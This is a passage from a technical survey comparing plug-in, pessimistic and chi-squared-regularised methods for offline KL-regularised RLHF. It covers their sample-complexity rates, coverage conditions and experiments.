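Zhao, Ye and colleagues also prove a fast rate under a weaker-looking condition, in which the data need to cover only policies whose KL divergence from the reference policy is at most 2ηB. The sample size is then of order C_KL·η/ε, where C_KL is the largest density ratio of any policy in this set. But C_KL can be very large. At η = 1 and B = 1, a policy within the KL limit can raise a response's probability from one in a million to about 18%, a ratio of about 180,000. With the same η and rewards between 0 and 1,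 the optimal policy can raise a probability by at most a factor of 2.72, so it is never such a policy.

### Data that cover the reference policy

Wu and colleagues build their argument on that last observation. Since the learner only needs to consider policies that are optimal for some reward between 0 and 1, coverage of the reference policy is enough. Their algorithm fits the reward by maximum likelihood to a fixed set of comparisons and returns the plug-in policy. Their Theorem 4 guarantees a regularised suboptimality of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, when the number of comparisons n satisfies

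n ≥ 6η·exp(2η + 1)·C·log(N/δ)/ε.

The coefficient C is the largest ratio of π_ref(a¹)·π_ref(a²) to the probability of the pair (a¹, a²) in the data. It equals 1 when the reference policy generates both responses. The definition uses observed frequencies, which would make C infinite whenever the dataset lacks a response that the reference policy can produce, but the proof uses the distributions that generate the data. With η = 1, C = 1, a thousand candidate rewards, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the theorem requires about 119,000 comparisons.

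The proof first subtracts from the estimated reward its average error under the reference policy. This doesn't change the plug-in policy, because the same constant is subtracted for every response to a prompt. It also turns the reward error into an error in reward differences, which can be estimated from comparisons. The mean-value bound then gives the average squared error in these differences for pairs with one response from an intermediate policy and one from the reference policy. The likelihood-ratio limit bounds this in terms of the average for pairs with both responses from the reference policy, and C is used to bound that average in terms of the error on the data.

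The constants in the theorem are not exact. Wu and colleagues write exp(2η), but the proof needs exp(η) because only one response in the pair changes its distribution. Ji and colleagues quote the greedy-sampling rate as η·exp(η)·log N/n. The "+1" in the exponent comes from converting errors in preference probabilities into errors in rewards. The proof divides by the slope of the logistic function once, but a squared error requires dividing by the slope squared, which makes the constant at least three times larger. At η = 1 the two corrections roughly cancel, and neither affects the 1/n rate.

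The exponential factor remains after both corrections. For rewards that span a range R, the exponent is proportional to ηR, and Liu describes the disadvantage of greedy estimation in this form. Wu and colleagues say it is unclear whether the extra dependence on η is fundamental. They consider it a reasonable tradeoff for avoiding the heavy computation of confidence sets.

They also extend the result to preferences that don't come from a reward, as when labellers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The target policy is then the equilibrium of a game between two players who each propose a response. The rate is still 1/n, but the factor 6η·exp(2η + 1) becomes 8η·(exp(2η) + 4η²·exp(8η)). At η = 1, the factor increases from 121 to about 95,000, because an error in the estimated preferences also changes the opponent's policy.

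### What "single-policy coverage" means here

Wu and colleagues call their condition single-policy coverage, which usually means coverage of the optimal policy, but their coefficient C measures coverage of the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives probability 0.9 to a response with reward 0 and 0.1 to a response with reward 1. At η = 5, the optimal policy chooses the better response 94% of the time. If the optimal policy generated all the comparisons, the data would cover it perfectly, but C would be about 248. The theorem would require about 248 times as many comparisons as it does with data from the reference policy.

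The probabilities that the optimal and reference policies assign to any response differ by at most a factor of exp(η), so data that cover one policy also cover the other, with a density ratio at most exp(η) times larger. For a fixed η, the choice between the two conditions therefore changes the constant but not the rate.

The four-action instance of Zhu and colleagues shows why this coverage is needed. In the unlucky case, the labeller prefers a₂ to a₃ in the only comparison between them. If the reference policy chooses all four actions equally often, then at η = 1 and n = 10,000 the plug-in policy gives the two bad actions a combined probability of 80%, while the optimal policy gives them 27%. The regularised suboptimality is 0.60, and it stays near that value however many more comparisons of a₁ and a₂ are added. Theorem 4 does not apply, because the data contain a₃ only once and a₄ never.

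If the reference policy instead chooses actions as often as they appear in the dataset, a₃ has a probability of 0.00005 and a₄ has a probability of zero. The estimate is as wrong as before, but the regularised suboptimality is only 0.00009. Both the plug-in policy and the regularised optimal policy choose a₁ or a₂ more than 99.9% of the time, so the error in comparing these actions with a₃ hardly matters. Because the reference policy is poor, the average true reward is still only about −0.95 under either policy, compared with 0.1 for the best action.

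### Simulations with linear rewards

Wu and colleagues test greedy sampling in small linear problems with six fixed actions. Prompts and actions are random vectors with five entries between 0 and 1, and the reward is xᵀWa for prompt x, action a and a random 5×5 matrix W. The main experiments use η = 1 and five repetitions. In each round, the learner draws one response from its current policy and another from the reference policy, observes which one the labeller prefers, and refits the reward.

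The paper compares the greedy learner with optimistic learners, which add an uncertainty bonus to the estimated reward so that they try responses they know little about. With bonus coefficients of 0.3 and 0.5, the optimistic learners converge at very similar speeds to the greedy learner. The greedy learner accumulates slightly more regret, which is the sum of its regularised suboptimality over all rounds, and also converges at η = 2 and η = 3. These results agree with the paper's online theorem, in which the greedy learner's regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds and scales with exp(η) and a measure of the reward class's complexity. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) extends that theorem, with the same factor exp(η), to preferences that depend on products of the two responses' features.

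The experiments provide little evidence about offline pessimism, because none of them compares the plug-in policy with a lower confidence bound on a fixed dataset. An online learner that overrates a response soon produces it, receives comparisons that include it and corrects the estimate, but a learner with a fixed dataset cannot collect new comparisons. The penalty is also strong at η = 1, where the likelihood-ratio limit is only 2.72, so even a large estimation error has a limited effect.

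### Games without confidence bounds

Two papers from 2026 extend the argument to games in which each player pays a KL penalty for leaving a reference policy. Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*, study two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Their algorithm estimates the payoffs from a fixed dataset by least squares and computes the equilibrium of the estimated game. The total amount that the players could gain by deviating is at most of order

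(η + η³)·C_uni·log(N/δ)/n,

where N is now the number of candidate payoff functions. An earlier pessimistic method for these games had a guarantee of only 1/√n.

This bound has no exponential factor, but its coverage condition is demanding because C_uni is finite only if the data cover every policy either player might adopt while the opponent plays the equilibrium policy. If the opponent has only one possible action, the condition reduces to all-policy coverage. The plug-in policy for a contextual bandit also avoids exp(η) under that condition. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that learners need this kind of coverage to solve zero-sum games from fixed data. Their proof uses the zero-sum structure to cancel the part of the payoff error that depends jointly on both learned policies, so the data need not cover that pair of policies.

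Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization*, allow m players whose interests need not be opposed. The data must cover every deviation by one player while the others follow the reference policy. The reference policy, unlike an equilibrium, is known in advance, so a learner can check this condition before training. The plug-in equilibrium again has a 1/n rate, but moving from the reference policies to the learned ones introduces a factor of exp(ηm). The proof relies on the players choosing their actions independently. For coarse correlated equilibria, in which players may coordinate through a shared signal, Chen and Zhang obtain only a 1/√n rate.

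## The view that the confidence bound belongs inside the KL objective

The fast-rate guarantees for the plug-in policy either include a factor of exp(η) or require data that cover every candidate policy. Other theorists keep the KL penalty and also lower the estimated reward where data are sparse. They use the KL penalty to make the loss quadratic in the reward error, and the confidence bound to ensure that only errors on the optimal policy's responses contribute to the loss. The first analysis of this combination proved a slow rate, and a later one proved the fast rate.

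### Two ways to add the penalty

Xiong and colleagues fit the weights θ̂ to a fixed set of comparisons by maximum likelihood and then offer two options. The first is the single objective from the opening section, which subtracts w_n·‖E[φ(s,a)] − v‖ from a policy's estimated value. The second lowers each response's reward separately to its lower confidence bound r̂ and returns the reference policy reweighted by exp(η·r̂). The second option is easier to use because any method for optimising a KL-penalised reward can take r̂ as input.

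It also works without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, using h(a) = (1/η)·log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) as an implicit reward. If Γ(a) is the deduction for response a, the optimal policy satisfies r(a) = h(a) + Γ(a) plus a constant. Substituting this into the likelihood of the comparisons gives the pessimistic version of DPO, which maximises the sum of

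log σ(h(winner) − h(loser) + Γ(winner) − Γ(loser)).

When the winner is the more uncertain response, the extra margin already explains part of the labeller's choice, so training raises the winner's probability by less.

For the first option, Xiong and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ 2·w_n·‖E[φ(s,a)] − v‖

for every comparison policy π that is optimal for some linear reward, where the expectation runs over responses from π. The right-hand side is the same as in the guarantee for pessimistic maximum likelihood, but J now includes the KL term. The proof is also nearly the same. The KL terms appear in both the true and the estimated objective, so they cancel whenever the proof compares the two for the same policy.

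The rate follows from a coverage condition on a single direction. Let v be the average feature vector of the reference policy, and let u be the difference between the optimal policy's average features and v. If Σ is at least c·uuᵀ for some constant c, then the norm of u is at most 1/√c and the loss is at most 2·w_n/√c, which falls as 1/√n. (Xiong and colleagues have an extra factor √d, which the proof doesn't need because uuᵀ has rank one.)

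This choice of v also makes the right-hand side zero when π is the reference policy, so J(π̂) is at least J(π_ref) however poor the data are, a guarantee the plug-in policy lacks. Since the reference policy has zero KL penalty, the learned policy's true reward exceeds the reference policy's by at least KL(π̂‖π_ref)/η.

The four-action instance of Zhu and colleagues shows how much these choices matter. The table covers the unlucky case, in which a₂ and a₃ are compared only once and the labeller prefers a₂. It uses n = 10,000, w_n = 0.05, η = 1 and a reference policy that is uniform over the four actions.

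| Policy | Probability of the two bad actions | Regularised suboptimality |
|---|---|---|
| Regularised optimum | 27% | 0 |
| Reference policy | 50% | 0.12 |
| Plug-in policy | 80% | 0.60 |
| Separate deductions, v = 0 | 3% | 0.22 |
| Separate deductions, v = reference average | 80% | 0.60 |
| One deduction per policy, v = reference average | 50% | 0.12 |

When v is the reference average, all four feature vectors are equally far from v, so each action loses 2.5, the deductions cancel, and the result is the plug-in policy. When v = 0, the two bad actions lose about 5 each and almost disappear. That deduction is too strong because the objective rewards staying close to the reference policy, and the learner does worse than if it had not trained. The single deduction per policy is safe, but it penalises any change in the combined probability of the bad actions, so the learner barely moves. A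 confidence bound inside the KL objective therefore does not automatically beat the plug-in policy when the data miss responses that the optimal policy uses.

### Where the usual proof loses the fast rate

Let e(a) = r(a) − r̂(a) be the amount by which the lowered estimate falls short of the true reward. For the policy that is optimal for r̂, the loss is exactly

J(π*) − J(π̂) = E_π*[e] − E_π̂[e] − (1/η)·KL(π*‖π̂).

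When the confidence bound holds, e is never negative, so the usual proof drops the second term and keeps E_π*[e], which shrinks only as 1/√n. Xiong and colleagues retain the KL term in their theorem for separate deductions, but they don't use it to improve the rate.

In *Nearly Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits under Single-Policy Concentrability*, the first version of *Towards a Sharp Analysis*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) show that no coverage condition can make the resulting bound shrink faster than 1/√n. Features have bounded length, so Σ can't be large in any direction and the norm of a fixed nonzero vector can't fall to zero.

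A small example shows how much the dropped term matters. Suppose two responses have true rewards of 0.55 and 0.50 and lowered estimates of 0.50 and 0.40, the reference policy chooses each half the time, and η = 10. The average shortfall is 0.069 under π* and 0.063 under π̂, so the two nearly cancel, and the actual loss is 0.0026, while the usual proof gives a bound of 0.069.

### How KL-PCB works

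The algorithm of Zhao and colleagues is called KL-PCB, for KL-regularised pessimistic contextual bandits. It assumes that the reference policy generated the data, and it learns from noisy ratings of single responses in three steps:

1. Fit the reward by least squares over a class of candidate reward functions.
2. Subtract Γ_n(s,a) = β_n·D(s,a) from the estimate, where D is the square root of the coverage coefficient D².
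3. Reweight the reference policy by exp(η·r̂), where r̂ is the lowered estimate.

The factor β_n bounds the estimation error on the data. Its square is 128·log(2N/δ)/(3n) plus a term of order 1/n, where N is the number of candidate rewards. With a thousand candidate rewards and δ = 0.05, the first term is about 452/n. For linear rewards, D(s,a) is at most the feature norm and log N grows as d·log n, so the deduction has the same form as in the linear algorithms above. Unlike in those algorithms, the learner must know or estimate the distribution that generated the data, because the definition of D averages over it.

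KL-PCB uses the same kind of estimate and per-response deduction as Xiong and colleagues' second option, and the improvement from a slow rate to a fast one comes from the proof.

### The correlation argument

The proof starts from the mean-value bound of the previous section, (η/2)·E_t[Δ²], where Δ = r̂ − r is now the error in the lowered estimate and π_t is the optimal policy for the reward r + tΔ. For the plug-in policy, Zhao, Ye and colleagues needed coverage of all policies to bound this average, because π_t depends on the estimate. With the confidence bound, the average is largest under π*, so coverage of π* is enough.

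Define G(t) = E_t[Δ²] for a fixed prompt. As t increases, the logarithm of π_t(a) grows at the rate η·(Δ(a) − E_t[Δ]). Differentiating the average therefore gives

G′(t) = η·(E_t[Δ³] − E_t[Δ²]·E_t[Δ]).

When the confidence bound holds, Δ is never positive, so write X = −Δ, which is never negative. Then

G′(t) = −η·(E_t[X³] − E_t[X²]·E_t[X]) = −η·Cov_t(X, X²).

A non-negative variable can't be negatively correlated with its own square. By Jensen's inequality, E[X³] is at least E[X²]^(3/2), so

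Cov(X, X²) ≥ E[X²]·(√E[X²] − E[X]) ≥ 0,

where the last step holds because the root mean square is at least the mean. G therefore never increases along the path, and its largest value is at t = 0, where the responses come from π*. This holds for each prompt and hence on average over prompts, which gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ (η/2)·E_π*[Δ²].

The intermediate policy is gone, and so is the learned one. Since the least-squares estimate is within Γ_n of the truth, the lowered estimate is within 2Γ_n, and

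J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2η·β_n²·E_π*[D²].

This is a fast rate that requires coverage of only the optimal policy. (Zhao and colleagues have 4η instead of 2η because they start from the looser form of the mean-value bound.) In their Theorem 2.10, the corresponding sample size for small ε is of order η·D²_π*·log N/ε, up to logarithmic factors, where D²_π* is the average of D² under π*.

This happens because lowering the estimates moves probability away from the responses with the largest deductions, which are also the ones with the largest possible errors. Overestimates move probability toward the errors. The argument requires the mean square of Δ rather than its variance. The variance determines the exact loss, but it changes at η times the third central moment of Δ, which can have either sign. As a result, a deduction that is equal for all responses increases the bound, even though it leaves the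 policy unchanged. In the example with rewards of 0.55 and 0.50, the new bound is 0.027, which is better than 0.069 but still ten times the actual loss.

### When the deduction improves the guarantee

Suppose η = 20 and the reference policy gives one response a probability of 0.9999 and another 0.0001. Ratings are 0 or 1 and average 0.5 for the first response and 0.2 for the second. In a dataset of 10,000 ratings, the second response appears about once. There is about an 8% chance that it has at least one rating and that all its ratings are 1, in which case its estimated average is also 1.

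The plug-in policy now chooses this response 69% of the time, although π* chooses it about once in four million. The regularised suboptimality is 0.49. The average squared error is less than one millionth under π* but 0.44 under the plug-in policy, so E_t[Δ²] rises steeply along the path. If the response has a single rating, the count-based deduction of Ji and colleagues lowers its estimate by about 4.2, which makes its probability negligible and reduces the loss to about 10⁻⁸.

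Each guarantee is (η/2)·β_n² times a coverage factor, so the guarantees can be compared on a common scale. The table gives the factor for this example and for the three-action bandit with linear rewards and direct ratings.

| Guarantee | Factor | Three-action bandit, η = 9.19 | Two responses, η = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in policy, data from the reference policy | exp(η) | 9,800 | 485 million |
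| Plug-in policy, all-policy coverage | largest D² | 3.9 | 10,000 |
| KL-PCB | 4 × average D² under π* | 11.7 | 4.0 |

KL-PCB has the smaller loss bound when some response is poorly covered and the optimal policy seldom uses it. In the three-action bandit, the rare action is the best one and shared features cover it well. The plug-in policy's loss bound is then a third of KL-PCB's, because the deduction can double the error and so quadruple its square. Language models look more like the two-response example, since almost all the responses they could produce are rare and bad. But the plug-in policy's actual loss may be far below its bound, so KL-PCB's smaller bound does not prove that it performs better on a given problem.

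### Why coverage multiplies the sample size

Theorem 2.11 shows that no algorithm can avoid paying for coverage. For any η above 4·log 2 (about 2.8) and any C* between 2 and exp(η/4), every algorithm needs at least a constant times

min(η/ε, 1/ε²)·C*·log N

samples on some bandit whose density ratio is at most C*, once ε is small enough. Earlier lower bounds contained η·log N/ε without coverage, or C* on its own. Here coverage multiplies the whole expression.

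The hard problems have many equally likely prompts, each with two actions. The reference policy chooses the rare action with probability 1/C*. The rare action's expected reward is 0.5 + δ or 0.5 − δ, chosen independently for each prompt. The common action's reward is lower than 0.5 by log(C* − 1)/η, which exactly offsets the KL penalty for shifting probability to the rare action. At δ = 0, the optimal policy would therefore choose each action half the time, so the sign before δ determines which action it favours.

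With η = 16 and C* = 50, the common action has a reward of 0.257. If δ = 0.05, a learner that hasn't determined the sign and splits evenly loses 0.005. Determining the sign takes on the order of 1/δ² = 400 ratings of the rare action. Only one rating in 50 is of that action, so the learner needs about 20,000 ratings per prompt. Halving the loss to 0.0025 requires detecting a δ of 0.035, which takes 800 ratings of the rare action and 40,000 in all. The sample size doubles when the permitted loss halves, consistent with a fast rate, but the factor of 50 applies at every level of accuracy.

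The two-stage method of Zhao, Ye and colleagues avoids this factor in its second stage because the improved policy would choose the rare action about half the time.

Theorems 2.10 and 2.11 have the same dependence on η and ε at high accuracy, but one measures coverage by D²_π* and the other by C*, and either coefficient can be larger. The lower bound shows only that some hard problem exists for each value of C*, so it is consistent with the existence of easy problems with a small D²_π*.

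The lower bound applies to both pessimistic and plug-in learners, so it doesn't establish that a confidence bound is necessary. It allows C* to be as large as exp(η/4), so even the best offline algorithm can need a number of samples exponential in η if the optimal policy relies on responses that the reference policy rarely produces.

### Experiments that vary coverage

Zhao and colleagues test KL-PCB in three settings. The first is a two-armed bandit from the lower-bound proof, with different reference policies and 100 independent trials per point. They regress the logarithm of the suboptimality on the logarithm of the sample size and obtain slopes close to −1, which corresponds to the fast rate. The loss is higher when coverage is worse.

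The second setting is a linear bandit with 100 actions and 20 features. The feature vectors and the true weights are random unit vectors. One reference policy chooses uniformly among all actions. Another chooses uniformly 10% of the time and otherwise picks one of the four worst actions, while a third chooses uniformly 5% of the time and otherwise picks one of the 20 worst. The best action therefore makes up 1%, 0.1% and 0.05% of the data, respectively. The curves for the three policies stay a consistent distance apart as the sample size grows, as expected with a multiplicative coverage factor.

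The third experiment uses MNIST, 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Each image is a prompt, and the ten digits are the actions. A classifier turns the image into ten numbers, and combining these with the chosen digit gives 100 features. One reference policy is uniform, and the other picks the digit 0 half the time and a uniformly random digit otherwise. The suboptimality differs considerably between them at small sample sizes, but the difference vanishes as the data grow. This fits the theory less clearly than the linear bandit result does, because a multiplicative factor should leave a constant gap on a logarithmic scale. The policies also differ only mildly in coverage, since the second still picks each nonzero digit 5% of the time, compared with 10% for the uniform policy.

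In all three settings, the reference policy both generates the data and defines the KL penalty. Changing the reference policy to worsen coverage therefore also changes the optimal policy, so the curves compare somewhat different problems. More importantly for the dispute over pessimism, none of the KL experiments runs the plug-in policy on the same data. The experiments support the predicted rate and the role of coverage, but do not show how much of KL-PCB's performance comes from the deduction.

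### Comparisons and private labels

KL-PCB also works with comparisons, where the learner fits the reward by maximum likelihood. As in the proof for the plug-in policy with comparisons, the analysis first subtracts an error b(s) that is the same for all responses to a prompt. The remaining error is never positive after the deduction, so the correlation argument still applies. The sample size is again of order η·D²_π*·log N/ε, and a lower bound of order η·C*·log N/ε holds at high accuracy.

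For comparisons, Zhao and colleagues define the coefficient D² with the most favourable b(s) for each pair of reward functions. Taken literally, this definition makes the coefficient zero, because b(s) can match the difference between the two functions at any single response. The concentration lemma they use gives a meaningful coefficient by setting b(s) to the average error under the reference policy. In the three-action bandit, the coefficient's average under π* is then 50, so the guarantee requires about 17 times as many comparisons as it would if the coefficient were 2.9, its value for direct ratings.

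Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, extend the method to labellers who don't want to reveal their preferences. Each labeller reports the true choice with probability α = exp(κ)/(1 + exp(κ)) and the opposite choice otherwise, where a smaller κ means more privacy. The learner knows α, so it can maximise the likelihood of the noisy labels. It then divides the usual deduction by 2α − 1 and reweights the reference policy. The regularised suboptimality is at most of order

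η·D²_π*·exp(B)·log N / ((2α − 1)²·n),

where B is the largest possible reward. The fast rate survives, but the effective number of comparisons falls from n to (2α − 1)²·n. A lower bound has the same dependence on n and, for small κ, on the privacy parameter.

They also train a one-billion-parameter language model on 38,821 comparisons of helpful responses. The table lists the model's win rates alongside the effective number of comparisons.

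| Privacy parameter κ | Effective comparisons | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97 | 53.0% |
| 0.5 | 2,300 | 55.4% |
| 2.0 | 22,500 | 60.7% |

The model before RLHF has a win rate of 53.8%, and DPO with the true labels reaches 70.4%. Strong privacy thus removes nearly all of the benefit, as the effective sample size would suggest. The gap to DPO at κ = 2 may come from the noisy labels or from the pessimistic deduction. The experiment can't separate the two because it has no plug-in policy trained on the same noisy labels.

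## The view that the KL penalty should be replaced by a stronger one

KL-PCB protects the learner by lowering every response's estimated reward. Huang and colleagues argue that a penalty on the policy can give the same protection without lowering these estimates, but that the KL penalty is too weak. The KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of the density ratio between the learned policy and the reference policy, while the possible reward error grows with the square root of that ratio. They replace it with a penalty based on the χ²-divergence and measure success by true reward alone.

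### How reward errors carry over to a new policy

Suppose the reference policy generates the data. Let Δ(a) be the error in the estimated reward of response a, and let ε² = E_ref[Δ²] be its mean square under the reference policy. For another policy π, write w(a) = π(a)/π_ref(a). An average under π is a weighted average under the reference policy, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E_π[|Δ|] = E_ref[w·|Δ|] ≤ √(E_ref[w²])·√(E_ref[Δ²]) = ε·√(1 + χ²(π‖π_ref)),

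where χ²(π‖π_ref) = E_ref[(w − 1)²] = E_ref[w²] − 1. (Huang and colleagues define the divergence as half of this.) The quantity under the last root is also the average density ratio under π, which the opening section listed as a coverage coefficient. With comparisons, Δ is the error in the reward difference between a response from π and one from the reference policy, and the inequality has the same form.

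Equality holds when the size of the error is proportional to w. So if errors can have any size, no smaller bound based only on ε and the density ratios is valid. A linear reward model rules out many patterns of error, so the feature norm can give a much smaller bound.

### Why a χ² penalty cancels the error

Suppose the learner maximises E_π[r̂] − (β/2)·χ²(π‖π_ref), where β plays the role of 1/η. Let C be the average density ratio of a comparison policy π, Ĉ that of the learned policy π̂, and J′ the expected true reward. Since π̂ has the highest penalised estimate,

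J′(π) − J′(π̂) ≤ ε√C + (β/2)·C + [ε√Ĉ − (β/2)·Ĉ].

Only the bracket depends on the learned policy. It is the possible overestimate of that policy's value minus the policy's penalty. The bracket is quadratic in √Ĉ and never exceeds ε²/(2β), however far the policy has moved. With β = ε/√C, the whole bound is 2ε√C, so only the comparison policy needs coverage.

With a KL penalty, the bracket becomes ε√Ĉ − β·KL(π̂‖π_ref), which has no such limit. The table shows a policy that chooses between one rare action and one common action with equal probability, with ε = β = 0.01.

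| Density ratio of the rare action | KL | χ² | Possible error | KL penalty | χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 | 4.3 | 0.023 | 0.008 | 0.021 |
| 100 | 1.96 | 49.3 | 0.071 | 0.020 | 0.246 |
| 10,000 | 4.26 | 4,999 | 0.707 | 0.043 | 25.0 |

At a density ratio of 100, the χ² penalty is more than three times the possible error, while the KL penalty is less than a third of it. For rewards between 0 and 1, the χ²-based penalty that Huang and colleagues use also keeps every density ratio of the optimal policy below 1 + 1/β, compared with exp(1/β) for KL. At β = 0.1, these limits are 11 and about 22,000.

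A larger β would make the KL penalty safer, but it would also keep the policy from improving where the data are good. Huang and colleagues construct a problem in which no β avoids both difficulties. It has two equally likely prompts and four actions. The reference policy chooses a₀ half the time, a₁ and a₂ with probability 1/(2n) each, and a₃ otherwise. On one prompt, a₀ has a small reward of log 2/(2·log n) and the others have zero. On the other prompt, a₀ has a reward of 0.5, a₃ has zero, and one of a₁ and a₂ has 1 while the other has zero. The learner knows everything except whether a₁ or a₂ has the reward of 1.

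With probability at least 6%, neither a₁ nor a₂ appears in the n comparisons, so the learner has to guess. Suppose it guesses wrong. A weak KL penalty then lets the policy choose the bad action often, and a strong one stops it from favouring a₀ on the prompt with the small reward. For every β, the loss relative to the policy that always chooses a₀ is at least 0.043/log n, even though that policy has a density ratio of only 2.

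At n = 10,000, the loss is 0.0127 with the best β for the KL penalty and 0.0013 with the best β for the χ²-based penalty. At n = 1,000,000, the losses are 0.0057 and 0.00003. The problem changes with n, as in the four-action instance of Zhu and colleagues, so this comparison concerns worst cases. It does not show that a KL-regularised policy fails to improve on a fixed problem as data accumulate.

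### From DPO to χPO

DPO's implicit reward is β·log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)). χ²-preference optimisation (χPO) changes it to

β·(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) + log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s))).

The change comes from a general rule. If the penalty is β·E_ref[f(w)] for a convex function f and the optimal policy gives every response positive probability, then the reward equals β·f′(w) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. For KL, f(w) = w·log w and f′(w) = log w + 1, which leads to DPO. For half the χ²-divergence, f(w) = (w − 1)²/2 and f′(w) = w − 1. The χ² penalty alone can make some probabilities zero, where the rule fails, so Huang and colleagues use the sum of the two penalties. The χ² part provides the pessimism, and the KL part keeps every probability above zero with any positive weight up to 1.

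χPO also clips the difference between the two implicit rewards in each comparison. The learned policy is exactly the optimum of the combined penalty under its own implicit reward, so the cancellation argument applies even though the algorithm never fits a separate reward model.

For rewards between 0 and R, a suitable β gives a pure-reward suboptimality of at most order

V·exp(2R)·√(C·log(N/δ)/n),

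where N is the number of candidate policies and V limits the differences in implicit reward. C is the average density ratio of the comparison policy, so this is a guarantee under single-policy coverage. It has the slow rate, like the guarantee for pessimistic maximum likelihood, but it does not require linear rewards or a confidence set. The best β depends on C, which the learner does not know. A β proportional to 1/√n works for all comparison policies at once, at the price of replacing √C with C.

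The guarantee does not use shared features, so in the three-action bandit with direct ratings it depends on the average density ratio, 25.3, instead of the linear coefficient, 2.9.

The theorem also requires preferences that come from a reward. Huang and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage is not enough when preferences can be cyclic. They give two problems whose equilibrium policies have density ratios of at most 2. At any sample size, every algorithm stays at least 1/8 away from equilibrium on one of these problems.

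### The summarisation experiment

Huang and colleagues compare χPO with DPO on TL;DR, a dataset of human preferences between summaries. The reference policy is a fine-tuned Pythia model with one billion parameters, and training uses about 93,000 comparisons. GPT-4o judges each model's summaries against those in the fine-tuning dataset on 512 prompts. The table gives average win rates over three training runs.

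| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO tolerates weak regularisation and long training far better than DPO does. But the difference at the usual setting (β = 0.05 and one pass) is within the noise, so the experiment shows greater robustness rather than a clearly better best model. The same β also means a stronger penalty in χPO, whose policy stays closer to the reference policy. Since the comparison includes no DPO run with β above 0.05, some of the robustness may come from the amount of regularisation instead of its form.

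The implementation also differs from the algorithm in the theorem. For numerical stability, Huang and colleagues raise the density ratio to a power of 1/4 or 1, and they choose the power and the KL weight by a small search for each β. Their parameter list gives values of 1.25 and 2, which appear to be one plus the power. If so, only the run with β = 0.05 and two passes used the full χ² penalty, and the other runs used a penalty between KL and χ².

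### Adding a supervised loss to DPO

Others agree that DPO's KL penalty is insufficient but keep it and add another term. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a policy that does best against an adversarial reward function. This reward function minimises a weighted sum of how poorly it fits the comparisons and how much KL-penalised reward the policy gains over a baseline policy. This is a softer version of searching a confidence set for the worst reward function.

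Liu and colleagues prove that the learned policy's suboptimality, measured by reward alone, falls as 1/√n when the data cover the comparison policy. For linear rewards, their coverage coefficient is at most the feature norm of the difference between the average features of the comparison policy and those of the baseline. Zhu and colleagues use the same norm in their guarantee, but Liu and colleagues' bound uses its square.

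The adversarial problem is hard to solve for a language model, because each candidate policy faces a different worst reward. If the set of reward functions is convex, as a linear class is, the order of the two steps does not matter. The learner can find the adversary's reward first and then compute the optimal policy for it. Substituting DPO's implicit reward turns this into

DPO loss + a constant × E_base[−log π(a|s)].

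The added term is the supervised fine-tuning loss on responses from the baseline policy, such as the preferred responses in the dataset. Liu and colleagues illustrate its effect with three responses and one comparison, in which a beats b. DPO's loss is smallest whenever b has zero probability, even if half the probability goes to a third response, c, which is worse than both. The supervised loss on a moves all the probability to a. Changing β would not help, because β only scales the effect of each comparison during training, while the supervised loss changes the direction of that effect.

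*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) develops a similar method. It adds the best policy's value to the reward-fitting objective. The sign of this term makes the learner pessimistic on fixed data or optimistic online. The offline guarantee is for linear rewards, which supply the convexity it needs.

Huang and colleagues use their two-prompt problem to show that the supervised loss can fail without convexity. The class contains only two reward functions, one for each guess about a₁ and a₂. When neither action appears in the data, the two functions fit equally well. The reference policy chooses a₁ and a₂ equally often, so the supervised loss on its responses is also the same for both resulting policies. Any fixed way of breaking this tie fails on one of the two possible problems, so the lower bound of 0.043/log n also applies to DPO with the supervised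 loss, for every β and every weight on that loss.

The example does not apply to linear rewards. If the class also contains all mixtures of the two functions, the supervised loss is lowest for the equal mixture, which assigns a₁ and a₂ a reward of 0.5 each. The learned policy then chooses these actions equally often, and their true rewards also average 0.5, the same as a₀'s. The counterexample is a serious objection for neural networks, whose reward functions do not form a convex set, but it does not affect the linear theory of Liu and colleagues.

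### Strongly convex penalties need no confidence bound

Zhao and colleagues reach an even stronger conclusion about χ²-type penalties, but for a different measure of success. Their objective is expected reward minus (1/η)·E_ref[f(w)], where f is α-strongly convex, meaning its second derivative f″ is at least α everywhere. Half the χ²-divergence meets this condition with α = 1, since f″(w) = 1. KL does not meet it, because f″(w) = 1/w approaches zero as the density ratio w grows.

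The algorithm fits the reward to ratings by least squares and returns the optimal policy for the estimate. By their Theorem 3.2, a suboptimality of ε in this objective requires a number of samples of order

η·log N/(α·ε),

where N now counts the candidate reward functions. This is a fast rate with no confidence bound, and coverage does not appear in it at all. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can improve on this rate for every strongly convex penalty.

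The proof depends on how strongly the policy reacts to a change in the estimated reward. Under a KL penalty, raising a response's reward slightly increases its probability at a rate of up to η times its current probability. As the learner moves toward an overrated response, it therefore becomes more sensitive to the error. Under a strongly convex penalty, the rate never exceeds η/α times the response's probability under the reference policy. The loss is then at most

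(η/(2α))·E_ref[Δ²].

Here the average is under the reference policy, which generated the data, instead of the intermediate policy in the KL bound.

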